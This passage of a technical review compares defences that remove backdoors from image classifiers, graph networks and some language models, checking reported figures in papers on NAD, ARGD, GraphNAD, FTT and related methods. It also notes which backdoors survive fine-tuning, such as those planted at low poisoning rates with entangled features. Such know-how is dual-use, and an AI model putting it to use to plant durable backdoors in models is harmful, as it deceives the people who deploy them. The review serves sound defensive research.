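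The other relative figures mostly agree with the raw ones, with a few exceptions:

| Comparison of ARGD with NAD | Printed | From the raw figures | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, CL | 45.14% | 44.35% | 4.24 |
| ACC, CL | 2.98% | 0.65% | 0.52 |
| ACC, Trojan | 3.23% | 3.34% | 2.57 |
| ACC, average | 2.08% | 1.70% | 1.34 |

The gain of "up to 3.23%" in the abstract is the Trojan figure. It matches the raw accuracies only if one divides by ARGD's accuracy instead of NAD's, but that choice changes the figure little. The error for CL matters more because it inflates the average gain in accuracy.

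Xia and colleagues give two figures for the average reduction in ASR, 53.52% and 57.72%. The lower figure is the average of the six relative reductions, while the higher one comes from comparing the two average ASRs. The preprint lists NAD's ASR against BadNets as 3.29%, but the conference version lists it as 3.62%, which is consistent with both the stated improvement and NAD's average of 5.70%.

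### Results with less clean data

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of clean data. These are averages over the six attacks, again with ASR before ACC:

| Clean data | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78 / 76.04 | 6.38 / 64.06 | 3.58 / 76.57 |
| 5% | 6.29 / 79.31 | 5.70 / 79.04 | 2.41 / 80.38 |
| 10% | 6.66 / 80.75 | 5.18 / 80.69 | 3.01 / 81.21 |
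| 20% | 4.38 / 82.17 | 3.91 / 82.31 | 2.64 / 82.52 |

ARGD had a lower ASR with 1% of the data than NAD or plain fine-tuning had with 20%. At 1%, ARGD was also 12.5 points more accurate than NAD, mostly because NAD's accuracy was poor. Plain fine-tuning was within about half a point of ARGD's accuracy, so the graph was not necessary to keep the network accurate.

NAD's results also differed greatly from those in Li and colleagues' experiments. With 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 17.6 points rather than 4.69, and the ASR was 6.38% rather than 35.93%. The attacks were not the same, which may explain part of the difference in ASR. But Gao and colleagues also observed a low ASR with a large loss of accuracy when β was too high. Xia and colleagues used the settings from the NAD paper and do not mention adjusting β for the smaller dataset. A lower β might have closed much of the gap in accuracy,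 but it might also have raised the ASR.

ARGD's average ASR rose from 2.41% to 3.01% when the clean data increased from 5% to 10%. More data is unlikely to have strengthened the backdoors, so variation of about 0.6 points between experiments seems normal, even in an average over six attacks. ARGD's lead over NAD was larger than 0.6 points at every data size, though it shrank from 3.3 points with 5% of the data to 1.3 points with 20%.

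### Results with newly trained teachers

Like NAD, ARGD can use a teacher with a different architecture from the student's. Xia and colleagues tried four teachers against the CL attack, each trained on the 5% clean subset. The student was always the backdoored WRN-16-1.

| Teacher | Teacher's ACC | NAD: ASR / ACC | ARGD: ASR / ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1 | 67.51 | 6.16 / 64.76 | 4.84 / 74.02 |
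| WRN-10-1 | 62.31 | 5.96 / 60.46 | 4.55 / 70.78 |
| WRN-16-2 | 68.93 | 7.98 / 66.63 | 5.46 / 76.11 |
| WRN-40-2 | 69.01 | 8.08 / 67.15 | 4.92 / 76.45 |

ARGD led by 1.3 to 3.2 points in ASR and by 9 to 10 points in accuracy. The fine-tuned teacher was still the better choice for ARGD. In the main experiment, it resulted in a similar ASR of 5.32% but an accuracy of 80.18%, 4 to 9 points higher than with these teachers.

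In Xia and colleagues' tests, the NAD students were 2 to 3 points less accurate than their teachers, while the ARGD students were 6 to 9 points more accurate than theirs. In Li and colleagues' BadNets tests with newly trained teachers, however, NAD students were 13 to 16 points more accurate than their teachers. This again suggests that Xia and colleagues gave the attention distances too much weight in their NAD runs. If so, ARGD may have kept more accuracy because its losses affected the student less, whether or not the relations between maps helped.

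### What the ablation can isolate

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out how much each contributes. Xia and colleagues report these averages over the six attacks, in per cent:

| Losses in addition to cross-entropy | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 6.29 | 79.31 |
| Node | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| Node and edge | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| Node, edge and embedding | 2.41 | 80.38 |

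Adding the edge loss to the node loss produces most of the improvement. The embedding loss lowers the ASR by another 0.62 points, about as much as ARGD's average varied between 5% and 10% clean data, so it may have no effect on the backdoor.

However, three of the four rows repeat the averages for plain fine-tuning, NAD and ARGD from the main table. The node-only row is therefore NAD with its own settings. In the NAD experiments β was in the thousands, whereas ARGD's formula gives the node loss a weight of 1 and averages it over the groups. Moving from the second row to the third adds the edge loss and probably also changes the strength of the node loss. The ablation does not show which change reduced the ASR from 5.70% to 3.03%.

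The released code may also contain loss weights that the paper omits. A large multiplier on the edge loss would explain how such a small quantity has so much influence. But a defender who implemented ARGD from the printed formula would then be using a different method from the one tested.

A better ablation would train with the node loss alone, at the weight it has in ARGD, and then add the edge loss without changing anything else. Another useful test would replace the teacher's edges with those of a different image. If the student ended up just as clean, its success could not depend on copying the right relations.

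### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers have built on the idea of matching relations. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, for example, extends it to networks that process graphs. Tests of ARGD itself are rare. Ying and Wu (2024), in *NBA*, compared it with NAD while proposing a rival distillation method. Like Xia and colleagues, they used WRN-16-1 and 5% clean data, but their poisoning rates were 5% to 10%. Their networks had stronger backdoors than some of the earlier ones, particularly for CL. The table shows ASR in per cent.

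| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.83 | 6.46 | 3.55 | 1.81 |
| Trojan | 99.85 | 5.61 | 3.26 | 2.33 |
| Blend | 97.83 | 5.23 | 2.77 | 1.16 |
| CL | 98.15 | 7.32 | 8.55 | 5.13 |
| SIG | 99.62 | 11.29 | 5.69 | 2.14 |
| Refool | 96.24 | 8.78 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Average | 98.6 | 7.45 | 4.68 | 2.77 |

ARGD again had a lower ASR than NAD against all six attacks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The average difference was 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 in the original paper. Ying and Wu were competing with both methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour ARGD. ARGD's advantage in accuracy almost disappeared, with averages of 80.28% for ARGD, 80.17% for NAD and 80.07% for plain fine-tuning. This fits the suspicion that Xia and colleagues' NAD runs lost accuracy because of their settings.

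Ying and Wu's own method, NBA, reached an average ASR of 1.52%, lower than ARGD's, but ARGD did better when only 1% of the training data was available. This is some independent support for using ARGD when clean data is scarce, although it does not show that the edges are responsible for ARGD's advantage.

NBA includes a loss similar to ARGD's edge loss. For each layer, Ying and Wu compute a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds together, and train the student to match the teacher's tables. A further loss makes the student match the distances between the tables of neighbouring layers. The ASR was 3.41% with the tables alone, 3.08% with the distances alone, and 3.86% with both, so adding relations between layers did not weaken the backdoor further. The differences are small and the tables are not attention maps, but the result does not support the idea that relations between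 layers are essential.

More recent comparisons tend to include NAD and leave out ARGD. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes two distillation-based defences, NAD and the method of Pang and colleagues. *InstantForget* (2026) compares its method with four defences from BackdoorBench, including NAD. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) tests NAD alongside plain fine-tuning and three newer defences. NAD left a Trojan backdoor on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 99.76% in that test, so ARGD would have had far more room to improve on NAD there than in either of the tests above.

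## Variants with relation maps, several teachers or no separate teacher

NAD and ARGD both compute attention on an image grid and usually use a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network as the teacher, but this copy may keep part of the backdoor. Some later defences compute attention for data that has no grid. Others replace the fine-tuned copy with several networks or with another part of the suspect network.

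### GraphNAD: attention without an image grid

GraphNAD, the defence in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, removes backdoors from graph neural networks. These networks take a graph as input, for instance a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each layer updates every node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours, and the network then classifies the whole graph. The trigger is usually a small group of connected nodes that the attacker inserts.

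A layer's activation map has C channels with one value per node, and the nodes have no rows or columns. GraphNAD therefore computes one attention value for each node v:

A(v) = (deg(v) / max deg) · (|F₁(v)|² + … + |F_C(v)|²),

where deg(v) is the number of edges at the node and max deg is the highest such number in the graph. Suppose that the squared activations add up to 10 at each of two nodes. If one node has four edges, the most in the graph, and the other has one, their attention values are 10 and 2.5. Teacher and student process the same graph, so this factor is the same in both maps. It only makes mismatches at well-connected nodes count for more, and none of the published ablations removes it to find out whether that helps.

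GraphNAD makes its teacher and compares normalised attention maps as NAD does, but it also matches how activations change between layers. For layers i and j, the relation map is

R(i, j) = (Fⁱ − Fʲ) / ‖Fⁱ − Fʲ‖₂.

GraphNAD uses the full activations instead of attention maps, so the two layers it compares need the same number of channels. ARGD reduces the relation between two layers to a single distance, while GraphNAD divides the change from one layer to the other by its size, which keeps only the pattern of the change.

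To compare the teacher's relation maps with the student's, GraphNAD uses the sliced Wasserstein distance. This projects each set of values onto a line and measures how far the values in one set would have to move to become the other. On a line, one can sort both sets and pair the values in order. For {0, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 6}, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, so the distance is √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. A comparison of this kind ignores which node each value came from, so it is looser than matching the maps node by node. The total loss is

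CE + β · (sum of attention distances) + γ · (sum of relation distances),

with β = γ = 1.

### GraphNAD's results

The tests covered three attacks on four datasets of 1,113 to 5,000 graphs. Using 3% of each dataset as clean data, or about 33 to 150 graphs, GraphNAD lowered the ASR to between 0.49% and 3.48%. The average ASR fell from 86.3% to 1.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average and by 5.7 points at most.

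These figures are less precise than they look. On PROTEINS, the smallest dataset, every ASR after purification is a multiple of 1/67 or 1/68, so the reported 1.47% corresponds to one graph. The paper describes its results as means of five runs, but such means would usually fall between these multiples.

The ASR on PROTEINS is also suspiciously low for a task with two classes, because every misclassified graph from outside the target class is assigned to that class. If errors were spread evenly, a clean network with 71% accuracy would have an ASR of about 29%. An ASR of 1.5% means the purified network either favours the other class in general or avoids the target class when the trigger is present. The backdoor no longer works as the attacker intended, but the network may still react to the trigger.

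The main comparison tests GraphNAD against anti-backdoor learning (an adapted image defence), a method that prunes nodes unlike their neighbours, and one that randomly removes nodes and edges. It does not include NAD, ARGD or plain fine-tuning. A preliminary test on PROTEINS comes closer to a direct comparison. With 5% clean data, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 42.45% for the attack GTA, and distillation of unprocessed activations left 41.08%. Even with 20% clean data, both left an ASR above 20%. GraphNAD reached an ASR of 1.49% with 3% clean data on the same type of network.

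The ablation gives these results, in per cent:

| Losses in addition to cross-entropy | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.66 | 91.18 |
| Relation maps | 10.31 | 90.00 |
| Attention maps | 3.61 | 89.71 |
| Both | 0.62 | 97.50 |

Attention maps alone removed most of the backdoor. The last row seems to come from a different test set, because 0.62% is one graph in 162, while the other three rates fit a set of 194 graphs. The gain of nearly eight points in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for combining the two losses. In a separate test of which layers the relation maps connect, the average ASR over all attacks and datasets was 1.1% with every pair of layers and 2.9% with neighbouring layers only.

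GraphNAD also worked to some extent with clean data from other datasets. To purify networks trained on AIDS, a set of chemical compounds, the defenders used two other public sets of compounds. Five of the six attack success rates were below 10%, and the sixth was 18.04%. Accuracy was between 81% and 96%, compared with above 97% with matching data.

In another test, the attacker knew about the defence and trained the trigger to keep the backdoored network's attention maps close to a clean network's. GraphNAD still lowered the ASR to 7.86% or less on all four datasets. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, although the paper describes the loss as minimal.

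### MULTIKD: several teachers in federated learning

In federated learning, a server averages the weights of the models that participants return after each training round, and any participant can return a backdoored model. *MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defends graph neural networks against this by purifying the averaged model on the server after every round.

The experiments have ten participants, and the server picks five at random in each round. All five returned models become teachers, and averaging their weights gives the student. The server does not fine-tune the teachers on clean data first or try to exclude malicious ones. The rationale is that backdoored models behave normally on clean graphs, so their attention maps for those graphs are still useful. The server needs a small set of labelled clean graphs, 5% of the test set in the experiments.

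MULTIKD sums squared activations at each node, without GraphNAD's degree factor, and rescales each map to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The attention loss for a layer is the average squared distance to the n teachers. This can be rewritten as

(1/n) · Σ ‖S − T_i‖² = ‖S − T̄‖² + (1/n) · Σ ‖T_i − T̄‖²,

where S is the student's map, T_i the map of teacher i and T̄ the average of the teachers' maps. The last term does not depend on the student, so learning from five equally weighted teachers amounts to learning from their average map. If one malicious teacher's value at a node is 2 and the other four have 0, the student's target is 0.4. The rescaling stops a malicious participant from dominating the average with very large activations, but several malicious participants could still shift it together.

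The relation loss uses the cosine similarity between the attention maps of every pair of layers. Since the maps have a mean of zero, this is simply the correlation between two layers' attention values. Every layer has the same nodes, so MULTIKD does not have to resize maps as ARGD does. The student learns to match the teachers' correlations, again with equal weights. The total loss is

CE + 0.5 · L_att + 0.5 · L_rel.

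MULTIKD lowered the average ASR from 62.3% to 3.8% across four attacks on four datasets, and raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 78.4%. FLAME, the best of the four rival defences, left an average ASR of 26.8% with about the same accuracy. MULTIKD's highest ASR was 8.60%, slightly above the 8% limit stated in the abstract. Some attacks were weak even without a defence, such as the Subgraph attack, which had an ASR of only 24% to 32%.

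When the participants' data followed different distributions, the ASR stayed below 10%, but accuracy fell to between 59% and 63%. In one case, accuracy was 6.3 points lower than without a defence.

It is hard to tell how much the teachers contribute. The student starts as the average of their weights, so its maps may be close to their average map even before distillation. MULTIKD also trains on labelled clean graphs, whereas the rival defences filter out suspicious participants, limit their influence or take a vote at test time. The ablation lacks an obvious control, which is to fine-tune the averaged model on the clean graphs without any teacher.

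The ablation does compare the other two losses. Attention maps alone left an ASR of 25.62% to 42.62% on three datasets, correlations alone left 14.12% to 17.70%, and both together left 0.54% to 6.84%. In GraphNAD's experiment, by contrast, attention maps alone did better than relations alone. The two experiments differ in many ways, so we can't tell from either whether relations between layers matter more than the maps.

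In *SPFL*, an earlier federated defence by Liu, He and colleagues (2023), the participants do the purification. Each honest participant uses features from its own previously purified model to supervise training of the shared model. Participants can therefore rely on a teacher they trust, whereas MULTIKD's server has to accept whatever models it receives.

### FTT: one network as teacher and student

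Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, in *From Toxic to Trustworthy* (2024), propose a defence called FTT that has no separate teacher. It adds small branches to the network at several depths. Each branch has an attention module, layers that adjust the size of the features, and its own classifier. The defender trains the whole network on clean data, and the branches learn both to classify the images and to match the attention map of the deepest section. The defender can remove the branches afterwards. The loss is the sum, over the sections of the network, of

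CE(section i) + β · d(section i, deepest section),

where d is NAD's distance between normalised attention maps and β is 0.03.

FTT could avoid one of NAD's problems, because its loss has no existing solution like the weights of NAD's fine-tuned teacher. FTT's new branches start untrained, and making them accurate probably changes the early layers too, which could disrupt a backdoor that depends on those layers.

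However, FTT starts with a less clean target than NAD. Its target comes from the deepest section of the untouched backdoored network, which has the entire backdoor, while NAD's fine-tuned teacher has lost at least part of it. If FTT works better than NAD, the reason must be how training changes the network.

FTT's second stage uses the poisoned training images without their labels. The network predicts a class for a slightly altered copy of each image and, if it is confident enough, learns to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. This technique, called semi-supervised learning, provides far more training data than the clean subset. But a defender who has only downloaded a finished network does not have those images.

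The main test used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. The attacks include one that uses low-frequency triggers and another, ATTEQ-NN, that adapts the trigger's position to the images, so the trigger can overlap the main object. Each cell gives ASR, then ACC, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | FTT, first stage | FTT, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
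| BadNets | 96.20 / 90.07 | 1.29 / 89.45 | 1.57 / 89.74 | 0.82 / 91.53 | 0.72 / 95.30 |
| Blend | 99.76 / 93.54 | 94.14 / 92.74 | 48.14 / 92.18 | 8.42 / 91.57 | 0.97 / 95.16 |
| Low-frequency | 99.05 / 93.01 | 93.57 / 92.33 | 75.47 / 91.72 | 3.79 / 90.16 | 0.57 / 95.53 |
| WaNet | 90.52 / 89.58 | 14.65 / 91.97 | 22.98 / 91.17 | 1.03 / 91.59 | 0.42 / 95.68 |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.63 / 87.64 | 99.47 / 87.24 | 99.27 / 86.43 | 8.41 / 85.35 | 6.74 / 94.31 |
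| Average | 97.03 / 90.77 | 60.62 / 90.75 | 49.49 / 90.25 | 4.49 / 90.04 | 1.89 / 95.20 |

The first stage is the fairer comparison with NAD, because both use only the clean subset. It left a much lower ASR than NAD did for every attack except BadNets, where there was little left to remove. The ATTEQ-NN results fit the idea that NAD is less effective when its teacher still has some of the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning hardly affected this attack, so a fine-tuned teacher would have kept almost all of the backdoor, and NAD's student did too.

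The tests do not show that dropping the teacher caused the improvement, because FTT also adds several classifiers, each with its own cross-entropy loss. These classifiers may account for most of the improvement, since the attention term is tiny. With the printed formula, the distance is at most 1.41, so at β = 0.03 the term adds no more than about 0.04 per section. One could test this by training the branches without the attention term, or by keeping the branches and taking the target maps from a fine-tuned teacher. The published ablation only removes one whole stage at a time. Without the first stage, the ASR was 99.93% for Blend and 99.36% for ATTEQ-NN, so semi-supervised learning cannot replace that stage.

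Semi-supervised learning seems safe once the first stage has weakened the backdoor. When the researchers varied the share of poisoned images in the unlabelled data from 0% to 75%, the ASR stayed at about 1% for three attacks and between 6% and 10% for ATTEQ-NN.

Results on other networks are harder to interpret. For WRN-16-1, the figures for NAD, plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning are identical to those Li and colleagues published, so they probably do not come from new runs. FTT's two stages reached 94.76% and 95.08% accuracy on this small network, but in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's tests the same architecture reached only 91.23% when trained on all of CIFAR-10 with correct labels. The branches may have made the tested network larger than an ordinary WRN-16-1.

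With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, FTT's first stage lowered the attack success rate of ATTEQ-NN to 0.98%, while NAD left it at 100%. But NAD and plain fine-tuning each reduced accuracy by 14 to 26 points in these tests, which suggests their training settings did not suit the network.

### Deep layers that learn from shallow ones

An earlier defence, SAGE, also distils within a single network but in the opposite direction. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Redeem Myself*, treat the shallow layers as less poisoned and train the deep layers to match their attention maps. They adjust the learning rate during training according to accuracy on clean images. Across eight attacks and four datasets, they report that SAGE cut ASR by up to 90% with less than a 3% loss of accuracy. SAGE did poorly in one later test, against *Megatron* (2024), an attack on vision transformers.

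SAGE and FTT teach in opposite directions within the network, yet both report large reductions in backdoor effectiveness on image classifiers. The direction may matter less than forcing distant layers to match while the network learns from clean labels. Testing both directions in the same network, with the same branches and learning rate, could check this.

### NT-ML: networks that teach each other

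In NT-ML, the defence in which two networks learn from each other, the teacher normally matches the student's activation maps. Huo and Wolter also tried attention maps instead. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 3.49% with attention maps and 3.30% with activation maps, and accuracy was almost the same.

Huo and Wolter suggest that merging the channels hides useful differences because their two networks are already so similar. The gap of 0.19 points is too small to need an explanation, whereas in NAD, matching activation maps left the BadNets backdoor almost intact. In NT-ML, the map loss acts on the teacher but the defender keeps the student, so an activation-map loss cannot directly hold the final network near its backdoored starting weights, though it may do so in NAD.

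When the more accurate, more backdoored network taught the other without learning from it, accuracy and ASR were both high. With the roles reversed, both were low. Mutual learning gave a low ASR with less loss of accuracy. Training the less backdoored network was slower than ordinary training, taking 112 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 compared with 51.

### Encoders, language models and image generators

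*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) uses the backdoored encoder itself as the teacher and an untrained encoder as the student. The student starts without a backdoor, but copying the teacher can still transfer part of the teacher's. An additional loss on each layer's attention maps is meant to favour the harmless part of what the teacher learned. Using an untrained student is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that students with random initial weights kept less of the BadEncoder backdoor.

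For language models, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) uses a small teacher trained on clean data to purify a larger backdoored student. The two models' features differ in size, so the teacher has an extra linear layer that converts its features to the student's size. This layer serves the same purpose as merging channels in NAD.

*CROW* (2024) needs no teacher. It builds on the observation that a clean language model's internal state changes only slightly from one layer to the next, whereas the small disturbance from a trigger can grow with depth. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 20%, it would be about 237 times as large after 30 layers. CROW slightly perturbs clean inputs and trains the model to keep the states of successive layers similar. Like ARGD, it constrains relations between layers, but it applies a general rule instead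 of matching another network's maps.

In a transformer's self-attention, many attention heads separately compute how much each word draws on the others. Jin, Li and colleagues found in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2026) that a trigger makes some heads focus on the same words in nearly the same way. They score each head by its similarity to other heads and its influence on the output, then train the suspicious heads to match the average of the safe ones. Finally, they fine-tune the model on a few clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads.

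The remaining ASR was between 8.54% and 30.45%, depending on the model, task and attack. Most of the reduction came from alignment. For BadNets on BERT's sentiment task, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 53.37%, alignment alone left 18.36%, and both together left 11.23%. Alignment alone reduced accuracy to 83.39%, and adding fine-tuning restored it to 91.09%. Unlike NAD, the method uses a triggered input to find the suspicious heads, so in practice it cannot be applied until someone activates the backdoor.

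*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) assumes even more, because the defender must know the trigger words. It removes backdoors from image generators by changing which parts of the picture respond to those words. Training the words' attention maps to match random noise worked best against triggers that alter pixels, while a blank map worked better against triggers that change the picture's style. Copying the maps of random words did not work.

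The table lists the variants with the most detailed results, plus SAGE. Their ASRs come from different data, networks and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it matches | Teacher | Clean data in the main tests | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphNAD | Attention per node; changes between layers | Fine-tuned copy | 3% of the dataset | 0.5–3.5% |
| MULTIKD | Attention per node; correlations between layers | Five participants' models, equally weighted | 5% of the test set | 0.1–8.6% |
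| FTT, first stage | Attention maps of shallow and deep sections | Deepest section of the same network | 5% of the training set | 0.8–8.4% on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 |
| FTT, both stages | The same, plus predictions for altered images | The same network | 5%, plus unlabelled poisoned images | 0.4–6.7% in the same test |
| SAGE | Attention maps of deep and shallow layers | Shallow layers of the same network | A small clean set | Reductions of up to 90% |
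| NT-ML | Activation maps in one direction, outputs in the other | Two networks that teach each other | 5%, plus the poisoned training set | 0.9–9.0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Jin and colleagues | Self-attention of suspicious and safe heads | Safe heads of the same model | A few examples, plus a triggered input | 8.5–30.5% |

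## Poisoning rate and the gain over plain fine-tuning

The first stage of NAD is plain fine-tuning, so the second stage is worth running only if it leaves less of the backdoor than fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues, who introduced NAD, measured an average ASR of 37.36% after plain fine-tuning and 7.22% after NAD, a gain of 30 points. Xia and colleagues, who introduced ARGD, measured 6.29% and 5.70%, a gain of 0.6 points. The two NAD results are close, so the gains differ almost entirely because the plain fine-tuning results differ.

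### Two different baselines

Both papers used WRN-16-1 and 5% clean data, but their attacks differed. The table gives the papers' stated poisoning rates and the ASR before and after plain fine-tuning, all in per cent.

| Attack | Li: rate | Li: before | Li: after | Xia: rate | Xia: before | Xia: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10 | 100 | 17.18 | 20 | 100 | 4.56 |
| Trojan | 5 | 100 | 71.76 | 20 | 99.81 | 3.57 |
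| Blend | 10 | 99.97 | 36.60 | 20 | 79.42 | 3.08 |
| CL | 8 | 99.21 | 75.08 | 20 | 45.94 | 11.42 |
| SIG | 8 | 99.91 | 9.18 | 20 | 99.98 | 9.12 |
| Refool | 8 | 95.16 | 14.38 | 8 | 100 | 5.96 |

Trojan and CL account for 71% of the difference between the two averages, while the results for SIG are almost identical.

BadNets, Trojan and Blend change the labels of the poisoned images. Xia and colleagues poisoned two to four times as much of the data for these attacks as Li and colleagues did, and fine-tuning removed more of all three backdoors. Both the poisoning rate and the result differed most for Trojan. This suggests that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to remove, and later experiments that deliberately varied the rate mostly support this.

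The rates for CL, SIG and Refool are harder to interpret because these attacks poison only images of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, 10% of the total, so an attacker cannot poison 20% of the data this way. Xia and colleagues may mean 20% of the target class, which would be 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set. Li and colleagues similarly state a rate of 8% for Refool on GTSRB, but no sign makes up more than about 6% of that dataset. Their CL attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 400 images if the 8% is a share of the target class, or 4,000 if it is a share of the whole training set, so it is unclear which paper's CL attack poisoned more images.

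Before any defence, Xia and colleagues' CL and Blend backdoors were both weaker than Li and colleagues'. For Blend, Xia and colleagues poisoned twice as many images and mixed in the noise at the same strength. More poisoning should have made the backdoor stronger, so the two groups' experiments probably differed in other ways that their papers do not describe.

The position of the BadNets trigger probably matters little here. Li and colleagues put the checkerboard in the bottom right corner and Xia and colleagues put it in the top right, but random cropping affects both corners equally. A trigger in the centre of the image can be much harder to remove. Li and colleagues tested whether one could evade NAD, because the main object is usually in the centre too. The ASR was 90.77% after plain fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

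They suggest that clean images overwrite the centre less easily. But when they dimmed the same trigger to 80% brightness, fine-tuning left only 12.65%, and at 20% and 50% brightness it left less than 8%. A 78-point jump for a small change in brightness suggests that the result of fine-tuning can vary greatly between backdoored networks.

The two baselines were also trained differently. Xia and colleagues trained the NAD teacher for ten more epochs, so their baseline had as many epochs as NAD's two stages combined. Li and colleagues fine-tuned until training converged. The extra epochs may have helped Xia and colleagues' baseline, although repeated rounds of fine-tuning brought no further improvement against BadNets in Li and colleagues' tests.

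### Why heavier poisoning can help the defender

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, then applied each defence. Without a defence, a higher poisoning rate usually gave a higher ASR. After plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger, the ASR often rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell, so an attacker could do better by poisoning less of the data.

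Wu and colleagues attribute the similar curves of the four defences to their shared step, fine-tuning on the same small clean subset. They then looked at why fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%. Before the defence, the network poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the clean subset correctly, while the one poisoned at 10% classified only 92% correctly. Fine-tuning also changed the neurons' average activations much more at 10%.

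The cross-entropy loss shows why the starting accuracy could matter. If the network gives probability p to the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is

p − 1.

An image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence therefore produces a signal of only −0.01, compared with −0.5 at 50% confidence. On a clean subset of 2,500 images, a network with 99% accuracy misclassifies 25 images, while one with 92% accuracy misclassifies 200. Fine-tuning has little to correct in a network that already fits the subset almost perfectly, so the weights change little and the backdoor can survive.

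This would explain the fall at high rates. The rise at low rates is easier to explain, because an attacker who poisons only 50 images often gets a weak backdoor to begin with. But the 99% and 92% figures come from a single comparison, and Wu and colleagues do not explain why doubling the poisoning rate made the network fit clean images so much worse.

A larger set of tests did not find the same dependence on the rate. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* compared rates of 1%, 5% and 10% with a modified version of the same toolkit, and reports that the rate made little difference for most defences. It used 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, or at most 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. It also pooled results across eight attacks, three datasets and four architectures, which could largely hide peaks that occur at different rates for different attacks.

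### Entangled features at low poisoning rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found a much sharper dependence on the poisoning rate. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 2% clean data and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Plain fine-tuning worked well at rates of 10% and above. At 1%, it left BadNets with an ASR of 99.83% and the clean-label attack with 94.83%.

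They also tried linear probing, which retrains only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. Linear probing lowered the ASR below 5% for every attack at high poisoning rates but had almost no effect at low rates.

To find out why, Min and colleagues plotted the features of networks with the Blend backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate group. At 1%, they were mixed in with clean images of the target class. Min and colleagues call such features entangled. If a frog with the trigger has the same features as an airplane, any last layer that classifies the airplane correctly will also classify the frog as an airplane, so the defender has to change the features.

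Separate groups make removal possible but do not guarantee it, since clean images give the last layer no information about which class triggered images belong to. The plots also show only one attack, in two dimensions. Methods that differ in how much they force the features to change provide better evidence. The table shows averages, in per cent, over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

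| Method | What the defender does | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Linear probing | Retrains the last layer | 90.8 | 94.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Trains all layers | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| FT-init | Randomises the last layer, then trains all layers | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| FE-tuning | Randomises and freezes the last layer, then trains the rest | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Feature shift tuning | Trains all layers and pushes the last layer away from its original weights | 0.4 | 93.3 |

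FT-init is a useful test of Wu and colleagues' explanation. Its random last layer makes the network misclassify most clean images, so training starts with a large loss. After training, the network still assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target class, probably because it could learn a new last layer for its old features. FE-tuning prevents this by keeping the random last layer fixed, so the features have to adapt to it, and it removed far more of the backdoor. A poor initial fit to the clean subset is therefore not enough to remove these backdoors.

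Feature shift tuning (FST) gets the same effect with less loss of accuracy. It starts from a random last layer w and minimises

CE + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖,

where w₀ is the last layer of the backdoored network and ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two point in similar directions. The condition on the length matters because w could otherwise make the second term as negative as it liked simply by growing. With a fixed length, w has to turn away from w₀, and the features must follow for the network to classify clean images correctly.

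FST takes ten epochs and needs no teacher. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR to 0.52%. Other researchers have reported weaker results. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, FST had only a slightly lower ASR than plain fine-tuning and was worse at restoring the correct labels of triggered images. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), FST left BadNets with an ASR of 13.10% on ResNet-18, compared with 43.96% for plain fine-tuning.

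Min and colleagues may also have fine-tuned their baseline too gently. They used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, while Li and colleagues started at 0.1. Higher rates worked slightly better against Blend but reduced accuracy more than Min and colleagues were willing to accept.

### What a fine-tuned teacher can offer

Min and colleagues did not test NAD, but their results raise a problem for it because NAD creates its teacher by plain fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that teacher could have an ASR close to 100%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* also calls NAD's effectiveness unclear when fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place.

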